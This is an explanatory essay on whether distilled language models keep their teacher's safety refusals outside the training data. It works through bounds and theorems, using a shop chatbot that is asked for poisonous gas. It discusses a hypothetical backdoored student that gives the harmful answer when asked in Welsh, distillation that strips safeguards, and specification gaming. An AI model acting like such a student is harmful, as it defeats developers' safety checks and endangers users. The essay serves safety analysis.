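# Can distilled AI models carry safety guarantees into situations they were not trained on?

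## Distillation and what a safety guarantee would mean

Knowledge distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller, so a developer can offer much of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the cost. Many teachers have also had safety training and will refuse, for example, to help someone make a weapon. A developer who distils such a teacher wants the student to refuse too, including in situations that the distillation did not cover. Whether the developer can guarantee this depends on what the training compares between teacher and student, and on what "guarantee" means, since people use the word loosely.

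Suppose the owners of an online shop for cleaning products want a chat assistant to answer questions about orders, returns and stains. An existing large model does this well and refuses when somebody asks how to fill a room with poisonous gas. But it costs too much to run for every customer, so the owners collect 200,000 customer messages, all in English, record the large model's responses, and train a small model to respond the same way. The large model is called the teacher and the small model the student. The 200,000 messages are the transfer set, the inputs on which the student is trained to match the teacher.

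### What the student learns from

The name "distillation" and the standard method come from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, who built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators. Hinton and his colleagues noted that a trained classifier gives some probability to every possible answer, and that the probabilities of the wrong answers carry information. For example, an image classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far more likely to do that than to mistake the BMW for a carrot. A student model that trains on all these probabilities learns more from each picture than one that trains on the label "BMW" alone.

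For a language model the possible answers are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Say a customer has just asked the shop's assistant for the poisonous gas, and pretend that a reply can begin in only three ways:

| First word of the reply | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
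| "Sorry" | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| "The" | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| "Sure" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The usual measure of the distance between two such columns is the KL divergence. It is calculated by multiplying the teacher's probability for each word by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, then adding up the results. The unit is the nat, and a perfect match gives zero. Student A is 0.121 nats from the teacher. Student B is only 0.006 nats away, which makes it an excellent copy by this measure, but it is twice as likely as the teacher to begin with "Sure".

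Training adjusts the student to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, give the standard form for a single input:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,H\big(y,\ \sigma(z_s)\big) + \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\sigma(z_t/T)\ \|\ \sigma(z_s/T)\big)$$

Here $z_t$ and $z_s$ are the logits of teacher and student, the raw scores that each model computes for every possible answer. The softmax function $\sigma$ turns those scores into probabilities. The first term compares the student with the correct label $y$ using the cross-entropy $H$, which for a single correct answer is minus the logarithm of the student's probability for that answer. The second term compares the student with the teacher, and the weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the teacher counts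 relative to the label. If "Sorry" is the correct label, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $T$ is 1, Student A's loss is half of 0.357 plus half of 0.121, or 0.239.

The temperature $T$ flattens both sets of probabilities before the comparison. At $T=2$ the teacher's 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 become roughly 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10, so unlikely words count more in training. Hinton and colleagues also advised multiplying the teacher term by $T^2$, because its influence on the student otherwise shrinks as the temperature rises. Language-model developers often drop the label term. Google's *Gemma 2* (2024) uses only the cross-entropy between the teacher's next-token probabilities and the student's, which differs from the KL divergence by an amount that doesn't depend on the student.

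All of this is logit distillation, which requires access to the teacher's probabilities. Sequence distillation needs only text that the teacher has written. If the teacher happened to write "Sorry", the student trains on "Sorry" as though it were the only right answer, and the developer can detect the 0.02 probability of "Sure" only by sampling many replies to the same message. Anybody who can chat with a model can collect such text, including people who distil it without permission. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that they may end up with the model's capabilities and none of its safeguards.

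In on-policy distillation, the student writes the reply and the teacher scores or corrects it. Student A opens with "Sure" one time in ten. When it does, a common scoring rule divides the teacher's probability for that word, 0.02, by the student's, 0.10, and takes the logarithm. The result is about −1.6, and because it is negative, the update makes "Sure" less likely. The teacher can then score whatever the student writes next. In *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) argue that the main advantage is that the student gets guidance after a wrong turn, when its half-written reply is one that the teacher's own texts would never contain. Many on-policy methods also swap the two models' places in the KL divergence, which gives 0.168 nats for Student A. This reverse form most strongly penalizes words that are likely for the student but unlikely for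 the teacher, which is the desired effect for "Sure".

In on-policy training, the developer still chooses the customer messages. In the experiments of *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), for example, both kinds of training start from the same task prompts and differ only in which model writes the text that follows. The shop's student model can train for weeks on its own bad replies to English messages without ever being given a message in Welsh.

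Current model families mix these forms. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026) presents a 30-billion-parameter model for agentic tasks on consumer hardware, distilled from Meta's larger Muse Spark. According to DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Glimmer*, Meta used logit distillation in the first phase of training and combined on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning in the last. Other students learn from several teachers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training more than ten specialist models for mathematics, coding and other domains, then merging them into one student by on-policy distillation, comparing probabilities over the whole vocabulary. *Motif 3* (2026) describes the same procedure with seven specialists, except that the specialist for each example supplies only the log probability of each token the student wrote. In such a model, the teacher whose safety matters for a given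 conversation is the specialist that scored it.

### Situations outside the transfer set

A novel context, which researchers also call out of distribution, is a situation that the transfer set rarely or never contains. The shop's assistant could run into one in several ways.

A customer might write in Welsh. The student may well understand the message, since a student usually starts from a model already trained on a great deal of general text, but it has never been trained to refuse in Welsh. Or the owners might connect the assistant to software that issues refunds and looks up suppliers' documents. Its input then includes whatever the software returns, and its output moves money. Song and Zheng point out that the actions of such agents change the environment in which they make later decisions, so more can go wrong than the wording of a reply.

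The third case is harder to spot because no single message looks odd. A conversation begins with a carpet stain, moves on to which chemical is in which bottle, and sixty messages later turns to the gas. The student wrote half of this history, which as a whole is unlike anything in the transfer set.

The words "hardly ever" matter in the definition because two Welsh messages among the 200,000 would not have changed much. The density ratio measures how many times more likely an input is in deployment than in the transfer set. If Welsh makes up one message in 100,000 in the transfer set and one in 1,000 among real customers, the ratio for Welsh messages is 100. If the transfer set contains no Welsh, the ratio has no upper limit.

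A student can mostly succeed on a kind of input it was not trained on, as the founding paper on distillation shows. Hinton and colleagues trained a large network to read handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's outputs. They then removed every 3 from the transfer set. The student, which had never seen a 3, got 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test wrong, and most of its errors came from a single internal setting that made it answer "3" too rarely. It recognised 98.6% of the threes once that setting was raised. Presumably the student had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" when shown other digits.

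The result is encouraging, but the repair depended on knowing what was missing, and the shop's owners don't know which situations they forgot. The researchers chose the new setting because it worked best on the test images, which included threes.

### What a guarantee has to specify

To be a guarantee, the claim that "the student is as safe as the teacher" must specify a property, the situations in which the property holds, the probability that it holds, and the assumptions behind the claim.

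The safety property must be defined carefully. The shop's owners want an assistant that never helps anyone make a poisonous gas, but a customer who asks which two bottles to keep apart should get a direct answer, and that answer overlaps with the one the assistant must withhold. Researchers often use a cruder measure, the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful or adversarial prompts that a model answers instead of refusing. Someone must also decide how to count abstention, when the student declines to answer or hands the case to the teacher or a person, because a student that abstains on every message is harmless but useless to the shop.

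The set of situations might be "English messages like last year's" or "any text whatever", and the second is far harder to guarantee. The probability usually has two parts, a limit on how often the student fails and a degree of confidence in that limit. A complete guarantee for the shop could read: in conversations like last year's English ones, the student helps with poisonous gas at most once in 10,000, with 95% confidence, provided that the customers have not changed and the reviewers who judged the replies made no mistakes. This guarantee does not cover customers who write in Welsh or the refund software.

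That is an absolute guarantee, a proven limit on the student's own rate of unsafe behaviour, whatever the teacher does. A relative guarantee limits only how much less safe the student can be than its teacher. The simplest kind follows from fidelity, the degree to which the student's outputs agree with the teacher's. Suppose that on messages from some source the two disagree about whether to help in at most 1% of cases. Whenever the student gives unsafe help, either the teacher would have given it too or the two disagree. The student's unsafe rate is therefore at most the teacher's rate plus one percentage point:

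$$R_{\text{student}}(D) \le R_{\text{teacher}}(D) + 0.01$$

The teacher's behaviour and the student's agreement with the teacher must be measured on messages from the same source, $D$. If the teacher gives unsafe help in 2% of cases on $D$, the student does so in at most 3%, which turns the relative guarantee into an absolute one. Combining a figure for the teacher's behaviour in Welsh with a figure for agreement in English gives no guarantee about the student.

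Both of these limits are averages, so they can hide failures concentrated on particular inputs. A student that fails on every message in some language can still have a failure rate of one in 10,000, as long as only one customer in 10,000 writes in that language. Anyone who discovers this can get the dangerous answer every time. The same holds for a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. A worst-case guarantee rules out both kinds of failure by covering every input in the set. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes the same gap for AI assistants in general: developers typically train for average performance, which can leave rare and catastrophic outputs uncontrolled, and there are too many possible inputs to search thoroughly. An intermediate guarantee could require a low average failure rate on every sufficiently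 varied collection of inputs within some domain. That would exclude failure across a whole language, if messages in one language count as varied enough.

Guarantees also differ in the kind of evidence behind them. A statistical guarantee comes from sampling conversations, counting the failures and inferring an upper limit on the failure rate for the source of the sample. The inference has a small chance of being wrong, and it covers no other source. A deductive guarantee is a mathematical proof, from the student's weights, that a property holds for every input in a stated set. But the proof needs a mathematical definition of the property, and nobody has one for "helps someone make a poisonous gas".

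### Iterated distillation and amplification

Well before most of these models existed, alignment researchers were asking whether distillation preserves safety. In 2018 it was central to iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He wanted AI systems that are more capable than people and still aligned, meaning roughly that they act on the values of the people they work for. Training a system to imitate a person seemed fairly safe but would limit it to what people can do. Rewarding a system for results could take it beyond that limit, but it might learn to pursue something nobody wanted.

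The scheme tries to get past this by alternating two steps, amplification and distillation. It starts with a model that learns to imitate a human overseer. In amplification, the overseer delegates parts of a problem to many copies of that model, and the team achieves more than the overseer could alone. In distillation, a new model learns to reproduce the team's work faster and with fewer resources. The overseer then works with copies of the new model, and the cycle repeats. The analogy was AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, in which a neural network guides a long search through possible moves and then trains to predict the outcome of the search directly.

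The scheme can produce an aligned system only if at least three conditions hold. First, distillation must robustly preserve alignment. Given an aligned teacher, training must yield a faster student that behaves as the teacher would have, without introducing harmful aims or losing anything important that the teacher values. Second, amplification must also preserve alignment. Third, some human experts must be able to reach arbitrarily high levels of skill by delegating in this way. The scheme did not include a distillation method that meets the first condition, so one would have to be supplied. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) announced the first experiments, which covered only toy algorithmic tasks that involve no values for a student to lose.

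An average-case guarantee would be a weak basis for the first condition. In each round the amplified team has to notice if the last distillation introduced something harmful, and a team that is reliable only on average can miss a rare fault, which the next student then copies. Christiano considered the difficulty of securing good worst-case behaviour one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI built with existing methods might be impossible. Small losses also add up. If each distillation makes the student at most half a percentage point less safe than its teacher, and amplification does no harm, the total loss after twenty rounds is at most ten points. That limit assumes that each round's guarantee covers the next round's tasks. But the purpose of amplification is to take on tasks that the previous model could not do, so every round brings situations that no earlier transfer set contained.

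## Why agreement on training inputs does not settle behaviour elsewhere

Suppose that, after training, the shop's student gives the same probabilities as the teacher after every word of the reply to each of the 200,000 messages, so the KL divergence is zero. Now suppose a second student computes exactly what the first does on every message in English, but explains how to make the poisonous gas when a message is in Welsh.

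The two students have the same training loss, because the loss is an average over the transfer set:

$$L(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(T(x_i),\, S(x_i)\big)$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the inputs in the transfer set, $T(x_i)$ and $S(x_i)$ are the teacher's and student's outputs, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a difference between them. The sum includes no Welsh messages, so changing the student's answers in Welsh does not change it. Both students have a loss of zero, but one behaves unsafely in Welsh, so a low loss alone does not establish that a student is safe in Welsh.

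Changing the training method does little to help. Training on correct labels as well adds terms to the loss, but they concern the same messages. In on-policy distillation, the two students write the same replies to the same English messages, so the teacher gives them the same scores. A final test on 10,000 held-back messages would also give both students the same result if those messages were in English. Some developers add a penalty for large weights, which could favour one student over the other, but it doesn't compare either student with the teacher in Welsh.

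The second student could be built as a model with a backdoor triggered by Welsh. This example shows that ruling out such a student requires a further premise about the deployment inputs, the models or the training process. It doesn't show that ordinary training would produce one, or even that this is likely. Most of the theory on this subject concerns which premises are enough and how demanding they are.

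### When deployment resembles training

The most direct premise limits how much deployment can differ from training. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of an input $x$ in the source of the transfer set, and $Q(x)$ its probability in deployment. Let $d(x)$ be the probability that teacher and student disagree on $x$ about whether to help, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $d$ in training. If the density ratio $Q(x)/P(x)$ never exceeds $W$, then

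$$\sum_x Q(x)\,d(x) = \sum_x \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,P(x)\,d(x) \;\le\; W\sum_x P(x)\,d(x) = W\varepsilon$$

Each input is at most $W$ times as likely in deployment as in training, so the average disagreement is at most $W$ times as large.

Without further information, no tighter limit is possible. In the earlier case, the density ratio for Welsh is 100. If a student always agrees with the teacher in English and never in Welsh, it disagrees on one message in 100,000 in training and one in 1,000 in deployment. That is exactly 100 times as often, the most the limit allows.

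Now suppose that a share $\lambda$ of deployment inputs never occurs in training. The student could disagree with the teacher on every one of these. If $W$ is the largest density ratio among the remaining deployment inputs, taken by themselves, then

$$\text{disagreement in deployment} \;\le\; \lambda + (1-\lambda)\,W\varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $W = 50$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the limit is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 50 \times 0.001 = 0.145$. A student that disagrees with its teacher on 1 in 1,000 training inputs could disagree on up to 14.5% of inputs in deployment.

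More training data from the same source reduces only part of this. If the owners collect enough extra English messages to cut $\varepsilon$ to 0.0001, the limit falls to 10.45%. Even with perfect agreement in English, it is 10%, because the second student is still possible. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, make the same point about learning from an expert's demonstrations. If the situations the expert meets in the new environment never occur in the old one, even infinite data from the old one doesn't determine how the expert would act in the new one. They get around this by letting the learner stop. Adding Welsh messages to the transfer set does reduce $\lambda$, but it doesn't cover situations the owners didn't think of.

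They would also have to know $W$ and $\lambda$. According to *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025), people who use density ratios to correct for a shift in inputs typically have to estimate them, and the correction can be fragile even when the shift seems minor. Long conversations make the ratios more extreme because the ratios for each message multiply. If each of sixty messages is 1.2 times as likely in deployment as in training, given the messages before it, the whole conversation is about 56,000 times as likely. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the limit passes 100% and becomes useless once $W$ reaches 1,000. Often no finite $W$ exists, because the training source doesn't cover all the deployment inputs. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes such gaps as typical of modern problems with many input dimensions.

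When the large ratios belong to rare inputs, an additive limit can be much tighter. Because $d(x)$ is never more than 1, disagreement in deployment is at most $\varepsilon$ plus the total variation distance between the training and deployment inputs. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of inputs. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a more general bound, with extra terms for the limited size of the training sample and for any change in the correct answers. In the Welsh case above, the distance is 0.001 minus 0.00001, or 0.00099. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the additive limit is about 0.2%, while multiplying by a density ratio of 100 gives 10%. But the distance is never smaller than $\lambda$, so when a tenth of deployment inputs are new, the additive limit is also at least 10%.

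### From probabilities to unsafe replies

Logit distillation reports a KL divergence, and the owners want to know how often the student will give unsafe help. Pinsker's inequality connects the two. For a given input, let $T(U)$ and $S(U)$ be the probabilities that the teacher and the student write a reply in the set $U$ of unsafe replies. Then

$$|S(U) - T(U)| \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(T\,\|\,S)}$$

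The same limit holds for averages over inputs, because the square root of an average is at least the average of the square roots. An average divergence of 0.02 nats looks like a very close match, but the limit is then $\sqrt{0.01}$, or 0.1, which allows the rates of unsafe replies to differ by up to ten percentage points.

A gap of that size can occur. If the teacher helps with a borderline question half the time and the student does so 60% of the time, their divergence is 0.0204 nats. For rare behaviour, Pinsker's inequality overstates the possible gap. Sorting all replies into "safe" and "unsafe" cannot increase the divergence, so if the teacher's unsafe rate is 0.1%, a divergence of 0.02 nats limits the student's unsafe rate to about 2.4%. That is well below the 10.1% that Pinsker's inequality allows, but still 24 times the teacher's rate.

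A student can have a low average divergence from its teacher and still differ greatly on one prompt. Suppose the teacher always refuses, and the student matches it exactly on 499 of 500 prompts but refuses with a probability of 0.000045 on the other. The divergence on that prompt is 10 nats, but the average over all 500 is 0.02 nats.

The divergence figure must also be for whole replies, but developers often report it per token. The divergence of a reply is the sum of the divergences at its tokens, averaged over the teacher's own texts. At 0.02 nats per token, a 200-token reply has a divergence of 4 nats. Pinsker's inequality then allows probabilities to differ by up to 141 percentage points, which sets no limit because they can never differ by more than 100.

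A cap on the probability ratio gives a much stronger guarantee. Suppose that, for every input $x$ and every reply $y$, the student is at most $M$ times as likely as the teacher to write $y$:

$$S(y \mid x) \;\le\; M\,T(y \mid x)$$

Summing this over the unsafe replies gives $S(U) \le M\,T(U)$. With $M = 2$, if the teacher gives unsafe help in 0.1% of cases, the student does so in at most 0.2%, and if the teacher never does, neither does the student. In the earlier example of how a reply begins, the smallest $M$ that works is 5 for Student A, because of "Sure", and 2 for Student B.

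A low KL divergence doesn't cap how many times more likely the student is than the teacher to give a particular reply. Suppose the teacher gives a certain dangerous reply once in a billion times and the student gives it once in 1,000. That is a million times as often, yet the KL divergence can be only 0.001 nats. Reversing the KL divergence, as many on-policy methods do, raises this to about 0.013 nats, which is still easy to miss in an average.

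In AI safety, the idea of the cap goes back to the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains the motive with an AI that is meant to win money on the stock market but whose goal doesn't include avoiding a crash. A quantilizer ranks a demonstrator's actions by how well they score on the stated goal, then picks at random from the top share $q$. If $q$ is 0.1, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was for the demonstrator. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's guarantee that if the stated goal leaves out only harms, the expected hidden harm is at most $1/q$ times the demonstrator's. If the AI can take even one action that the demonstrator never takes, the expected harm has no limit.

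Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks and games, and pointed out that the guarantee applies to the exact distribution, which a neural network trained on samples only approximates. Distillation has the same problem. A student can be close to its teacher on average and still far exceed the cap on a reply that was never sampled. Caps on single tokens also multiply over the length of a reply, so a student that is at most 1.05 times as likely as the teacher to choose any token can be about 17,000 times as likely to write a particular 200-token reply.

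The owners could enforce a cap in Welsh by computing the teacher's probabilities for every incoming message and adjusting the student's to stay within it. But they would then be running the large model for every customer, the expense distillation was meant to avoid.

### Exceptions and what they cost

Some students provably match their teachers on every possible input, including inputs unlike any they were trained on. *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (Phuong and Lampert, 2019) studies teachers and students that are linear classifiers, which multiply each of the $d$ numbers describing an input by a weight, add up the results, and output yes if the total is at least zero. The student trains on the teacher's probabilities, and each probability determines the teacher's exact total for that input. Each example therefore gives an equation in $d$ unknown weights, and $d$ independent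 equations have one solution. Phuong and Lampert proved that training recovers the teacher's weights exactly once the number of examples reaches $d$.

With fewer than $d$ examples, the student learns only the part of the teacher's weights that lies in the directions along which its training inputs vary. This is because gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce the loss, changes the student's weights only in those directions.

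A toy version of the shop shows how much this matters. Let the teacher's total start at −1, gain 3 if the message contains an English request for the gas, and gain 3 if it contains a Welsh one. The teacher refuses when the total is positive. The student starts with all its weights at zero and trains on English messages:

| Message | Teacher's total | Student's total |
|---|---|---|
| English, about an order | −1 | −1 |
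| English, asks for the gas | 2 | 2 |
| Welsh, asks for the gas | 2 | −1 |

Two English messages, one of each kind, are enough to determine the −1 and the English weight of 3. The Welsh weight stays at zero however many more English messages are added, so the student helps with the gas when asked in Welsh. The theorem doesn't apply, even with 200,000 examples and only three weights, because it assumes inputs that vary in every direction. Any Welsh weight would give the same training loss, and setting it to −100 produces the second student.

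The theorem also requires that teacher and student both be linear, that the student be trained on probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, that its weights start at zero, and that training run until it converges. Phuong and Lampert extended the result to deep linear networks, which stack several linear layers and must start from small weights instead of zero. Language models are not linear, and nobody has a comparable count of how many examples would determine one. Sequence distillation also does not meet the condition on probabilities.

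A recent result drops the linear models and asks for something else. Li and He (2026), in *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation*, compare the generalisation gaps of student and teacher. A model's generalisation gap is its average loss on fresh data minus its average loss on its own training data. They proved that

$$\mathrm{gen}_S \;\le\; \mathrm{gen}_T + \sigma\sqrt{2K_n}$$

where $\sigma$ describes how much the teacher's gap varies from one training run to another. $K_n$ is a KL divergence between two whole training processes, the one that produced the teacher from real data and the one that produced the student from the teacher's answers. It has one part for the difference between the teacher's answers and the real ones, and another for the difference between the two training algorithms.

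The bound is useful only if the two processes are close. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, there are 200,000 examples, and replacing one example changes the teacher's loss on any input by at most one part in 200,000. Li and He's formula then gives a $\sigma$ of about 0.0034. If $K_n$ is 100 nats, the student's gap can exceed the teacher's by about 0.05. But Li and He note that $K_n$ may grow in proportion to the number of examples. At half a nat per example, the bound lets the student's gap exceed the teacher's by 1.5, which is more than the largest possible loss.

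Li and He measure both models on fresh data from the same population as the training data. For the shop, their bound therefore covers next week's English messages but not messages in Welsh, even when the bound is tight.

### Examples of the new situation without the teacher's answers

Suppose the owners obtain Welsh messages but no teacher replies to them. They can still see what the new inputs look like. This is a domain adaptation problem, in which a learner has answers for inputs from one source but not for those from a second, and must do well on the second. Many methods assume that any given input has the same correct answer in both sources, an assumption called covariate shift. In distillation this holds automatically if "correct" means "what the teacher would do", because the same teacher answers in both languages.

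A learner can do well on its training inputs and fail on new ones even if the correct answer to each input stays the same. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with evenly spaced points on a line. The training inputs are the odd-numbered points, all with the answer "no", and the new inputs are the even-numbered points, all with the answer "yes". No point changes its answer, and if the spacing is tiny, any stretch of the line contains nearly the same share of the training inputs as of the new ones. A learner that picks the best single cut-off for the odd points still gets nearly all the even points wrong.

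They then proved that no learning method can guarantee success. Suppose two teachers agree on the odd points and give opposite answers on every even point. The learner sees the same data from either teacher. Whatever classifier it produces, the error rates on the even points under the two teachers add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more. For any learner and any amount of data, there is therefore a teacher for which the learner has at least a one-half probability of getting at least half of the new inputs wrong, and guessing by coin flip would do about as well.

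A popular response is to give more weight to the training examples that most resemble the new inputs. The owners might emphasise English messages about subjects that come up often in the Welsh pile. Ben-David and colleagues describe pairs of problems that look the same to the learner. In each pair, this reweighting cuts the error from nearly 100% to nearly zero on one problem and raises it from nearly zero to nearly 100% on the other.

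Success is guaranteed if the two sources are close and the set of classifiers from which the learner chooses contains one that does well on both. Ben-David and colleagues showed that the guarantee fails if either assumption is dropped. A large network offers a richer set of classifiers, which is more likely to contain a good one but can also make the sources count as further apart, because closeness depends on what the classifiers can distinguish. A network that can recognise Welsh can treat Welsh messages differently from English ones, so the two languages are far apart by this measure.

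Two years later Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even under very strong assumptions, the required number of examples can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. They also described cases in which examples without answers, which are cheaper to collect, provably help and can make up most of the data. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) argues that people have read too much into such hardness results, which show only that some class of problems has no efficient solution. That seems right, and Ben-David and colleagues themselves say that domain adaptation clearly works in practice. But to give a guarantee, the developer has to show that their problem is not one of the hard ones, which the training data can't establish.

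Distillation allows a remedy that the theorems exclude, because the owners can query the teacher. They can send it the Welsh messages and train the student on its replies. This works for every situation they have examples of, but no others.

### What ordinary training leaves open

The second student and the odd and even points are contrived. D'Amour, Heller and a large group of colleagues, mostly at Google, looked for the same effect in ordinary training in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on data like the training data. Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, the number of infections grows at a rate that depends on how fast the disease spreads and how long people stay infectious. A disease with a transmission rate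 of 0.3 per day and an infectious period of ten days starts out growing at 0.2 per day, and so does one with a transmission rate of 0.7 per day and an infectious period of two days. Someone who fits the standard model to the early case numbers can't tell the two apart, even though in that model 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and under 5% at the peak of the second.

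They then trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50, changing only the random seed, which determines random details of training such as the starting weights. On ordinary test photographs, the copies were almost equally accurate, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, over twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs gave little indication of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

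The copies also differed in which images they got wrong. Two copies gave different answers on 24.5% of ordinary photographs of certain kinds of object, and on 50.9% of photographs of the same kinds of object in unusual positions and settings. Copies of a larger classifier with much more prior training disagreed less often, on 9.4% and 25.3%, but their rate of disagreement also more than doubled on the unusual photographs.

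D'Amour and colleagues also found this effect in BERT, an early language model. They trained it 100 times to work out which person a pronoun refers to, and its accuracy was always between 96.0% and 96.5%. To check how far each trained model relied on stereotypes, they compared its associations between professions and gender with American employment figures. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so models with nearly the same accuracy relied on gender to quite different degrees.

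None of these models was distilled, and distillation could reduce the variation. A teacher's probabilities carry more information than labels, and a student that shares the teacher's starting weights may resemble it in ways that matching it on the transfer set doesn't require. But the experiments show that chance differences in ordinary training can determine how a model behaves on unfamiliar inputs, even without an attacker or a mistake by the developer.

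Many engineers would still find the second student far-fetched, with good reason, because neural networks don't usually behave one way on the training inputs and arbitrarily everywhere else. Hinton and colleagues' small network recognised nearly all the threes after one adjustment, although its training inputs included no threes. A student that has a good command of Welsh and has learned to refuse in English will quite possibly refuse in Welsh too. The owners could use such evidence to estimate how likely the student is to behave safely outside its training inputs, and more of it would justify a higher estimate.

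A student can generalise in a regular way and still follow the wrong rule. "Refuse requests for poisonous gas" and "refuse messages that contain these English words" are both simple rules that fit the transfer set. In the toy shop, the student that fails in Welsh is the simplest possible by one common standard, because it has the smallest weights that fit the data. D'Amour and colleagues found something similar in simplified neural networks whose first layer is random and whose other weights are the smallest that fit the data. For each such network, some slight shift of the inputs roughly tripled its error but hardly affected another network with the same accuracy on unshifted inputs.

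A proof can use the models' regularity only if it is stated as a numerical bound. For example, suppose that the refusal probabilities of teacher and student each change by at most 0.5 for every unit of distance between two inputs. If the two models agree perfectly on a transfer-set message, they differ by at most 0.3 on a message 0.3 units away. But this argument requires a proof that the 0.5 bound holds for both networks. It also requires a measure of distance that places a Welsh message close to its English translation. Such a measure makes the bound harder to prove, because each model must then give the two messages similar refusal probabilities.

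To test whether training has left behaviour in Welsh undetermined, the owners can train two students with different seeds and give both the same Welsh messages. Wherever the two disagree about whether to help, at least one of them must disagree with the teacher. If they differ on 25% of the messages, at least one departs from the teacher on 12.5% or more. The owners can learn this without running the teacher. Agreement between the students would be much weaker evidence. Fifty students trained in the toy shop would all agree about Welsh, because each would still have a Welsh weight of zero.

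## How errors build up when the student continues its own output

A customer who writes in Welsh gives the student an input its training didn't cover. The student can also produce such inputs itself, because every word it writes becomes part of the input for the next word. Suppose the shop's student learned from the teacher's written replies, and it answers an English request for the gas with "Sure". Nearly all the teacher's replies to such requests begin with "Sorry", so the transfer set has hardly any examples of how to continue one that begins with "Sure". The student might still refuse in the next sentence, or it might help, and each word it adds can take the text further from anything the teacher wrote.

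Errors in actions build up in the same way. If the assistant sends a refund to the wrong account, it then faces an angry customer and a wrong balance, and if the teacher never made this mistake, the student has no examples of how to fix it. Researchers call this compounding error and first studied it in imitation learning, where a robot or program learns to act from demonstrations. In that field, training only on the teacher's demonstrations is called behaviour cloning, and sequence distillation is behaviour cloning with tokens as the actions.

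### From one mistake to a thousand

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the damage from a student's errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Let $T$ be the number of steps in the task. A state is everything that bears on the next step, which for a language model is the text so far. An error is any departure from what the teacher would do. Let $\varepsilon$ be the student's average error rate over the $T$ steps, in states that the teacher reaches.

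Write $e_t$ for the probability that the student errs at step $t$ if the teacher has taken all the earlier steps. These probabilities average $\varepsilon$, so they add up to $T\varepsilon$. Until its first error the student is still on the teacher's path, so the probability that the first error comes at step $t$ is at most $e_t$. After that, the training says nothing about the student, which could get every remaining step wrong. That makes at most $T$ errors in all, and therefore

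$$\text{expected errors} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t \cdot T \;=\; T \cdot T\varepsilon \;=\; T^2\varepsilon$$

With $T = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the limit is 1,000 errors, or one at every step. A student can reach this limit. For example, a student might always err at the first step but get the other 999 right if the teacher took the first step for it. Its error rate on the teacher's states is exactly 0.001. When it runs alone, it errs at the first step and at every step after that.

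A less contrived student has a 0.001 chance of erring at each step on the teacher's path, and gets everything wrong after its first error:

| Steps | $T\varepsilon$ | Expected errors of this student | $T^2\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Now let $\varepsilon$ be the error rate in the states that the student itself reaches. The expected number of errors is then simply $T\varepsilon$, which is 1 for the thousand-step task. But one error can be costly for a long time afterwards, as the wrong refund is. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, handled this by comparing a series of imaginary runs. In the first, the teacher takes every step. In the next, the student takes one step and the teacher finishes, then the student takes two,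 and so on until the student takes all $T$. Neighbouring runs differ only in who takes a single step, and at that step the student is in a state it reached itself. If one wrong step, with the teacher in charge afterwards, adds at most $u$ to the total cost, the $T$ differences add up to

$$J(\text{student}) \;\le\; J(\text{teacher}) + u\,T\varepsilon$$

where $J$ is the expected cost of a whole run. When mistakes are recoverable, the teacher could get back on course within a few steps, so $u$ is small. With $u = 5$, the student's mistakes add at most 5 to the cost. If even the teacher couldn't recover, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the limit is 1,000 again.

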